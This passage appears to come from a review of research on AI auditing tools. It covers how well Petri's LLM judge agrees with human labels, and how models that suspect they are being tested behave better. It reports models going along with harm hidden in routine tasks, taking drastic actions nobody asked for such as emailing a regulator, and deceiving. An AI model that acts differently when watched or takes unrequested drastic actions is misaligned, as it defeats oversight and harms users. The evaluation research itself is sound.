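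Two later papers tested Petri's judge. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, labelled 65 transcripts for whether the target had said it suspected it was being tested. A judge that scored one dimension per call matched their labels better than the default judge, which scores every dimension at once. Lee and colleagues found no such difference in their pilot for CheckEval, but they used short texts and fewer questions. All 65 transcripts had already been flagged for suspicion, so they can't be used to estimate how often the judge overlooks it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) measured agreement between three judge models and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 for harmful compliance and 0.75 for sycophancy. Two of the judges ranked transcripts similarly (correlations of 0.88 to 0.92), while the third agreed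 with them less (0.60 to 0.73).

A correct score can still mislead, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with real users. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed target models an audit transcript beside a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the models would choose the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 1%. The researchers then had the auditor revise each message using the target's feedback, which raised the figures to 26% and 6%.

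In the more realistic audits, scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the four models but fell for GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused blunt harmful requests, but it often went along with harm that the auditor had worked into routine tasks. GPT-5.5's high scores had come largely from drastic actions that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic scenarios no longer provoked these. The revisions changed the situations as well as their realism, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the models' suspicion that they were being tested.

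A low score can also mean that the target model never noticed the opportunity to misbehave. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), changes meant to make the audits more realistic reduced how often some models took drastic action on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the changes had made the temptations less obvious, and some models had missed or ignored them. They also warn that scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute level depends on how many scenarios could provoke the behaviour. Finding deception in 5% of audits, for example, doesn't mean that the model deceives 5% of its users.
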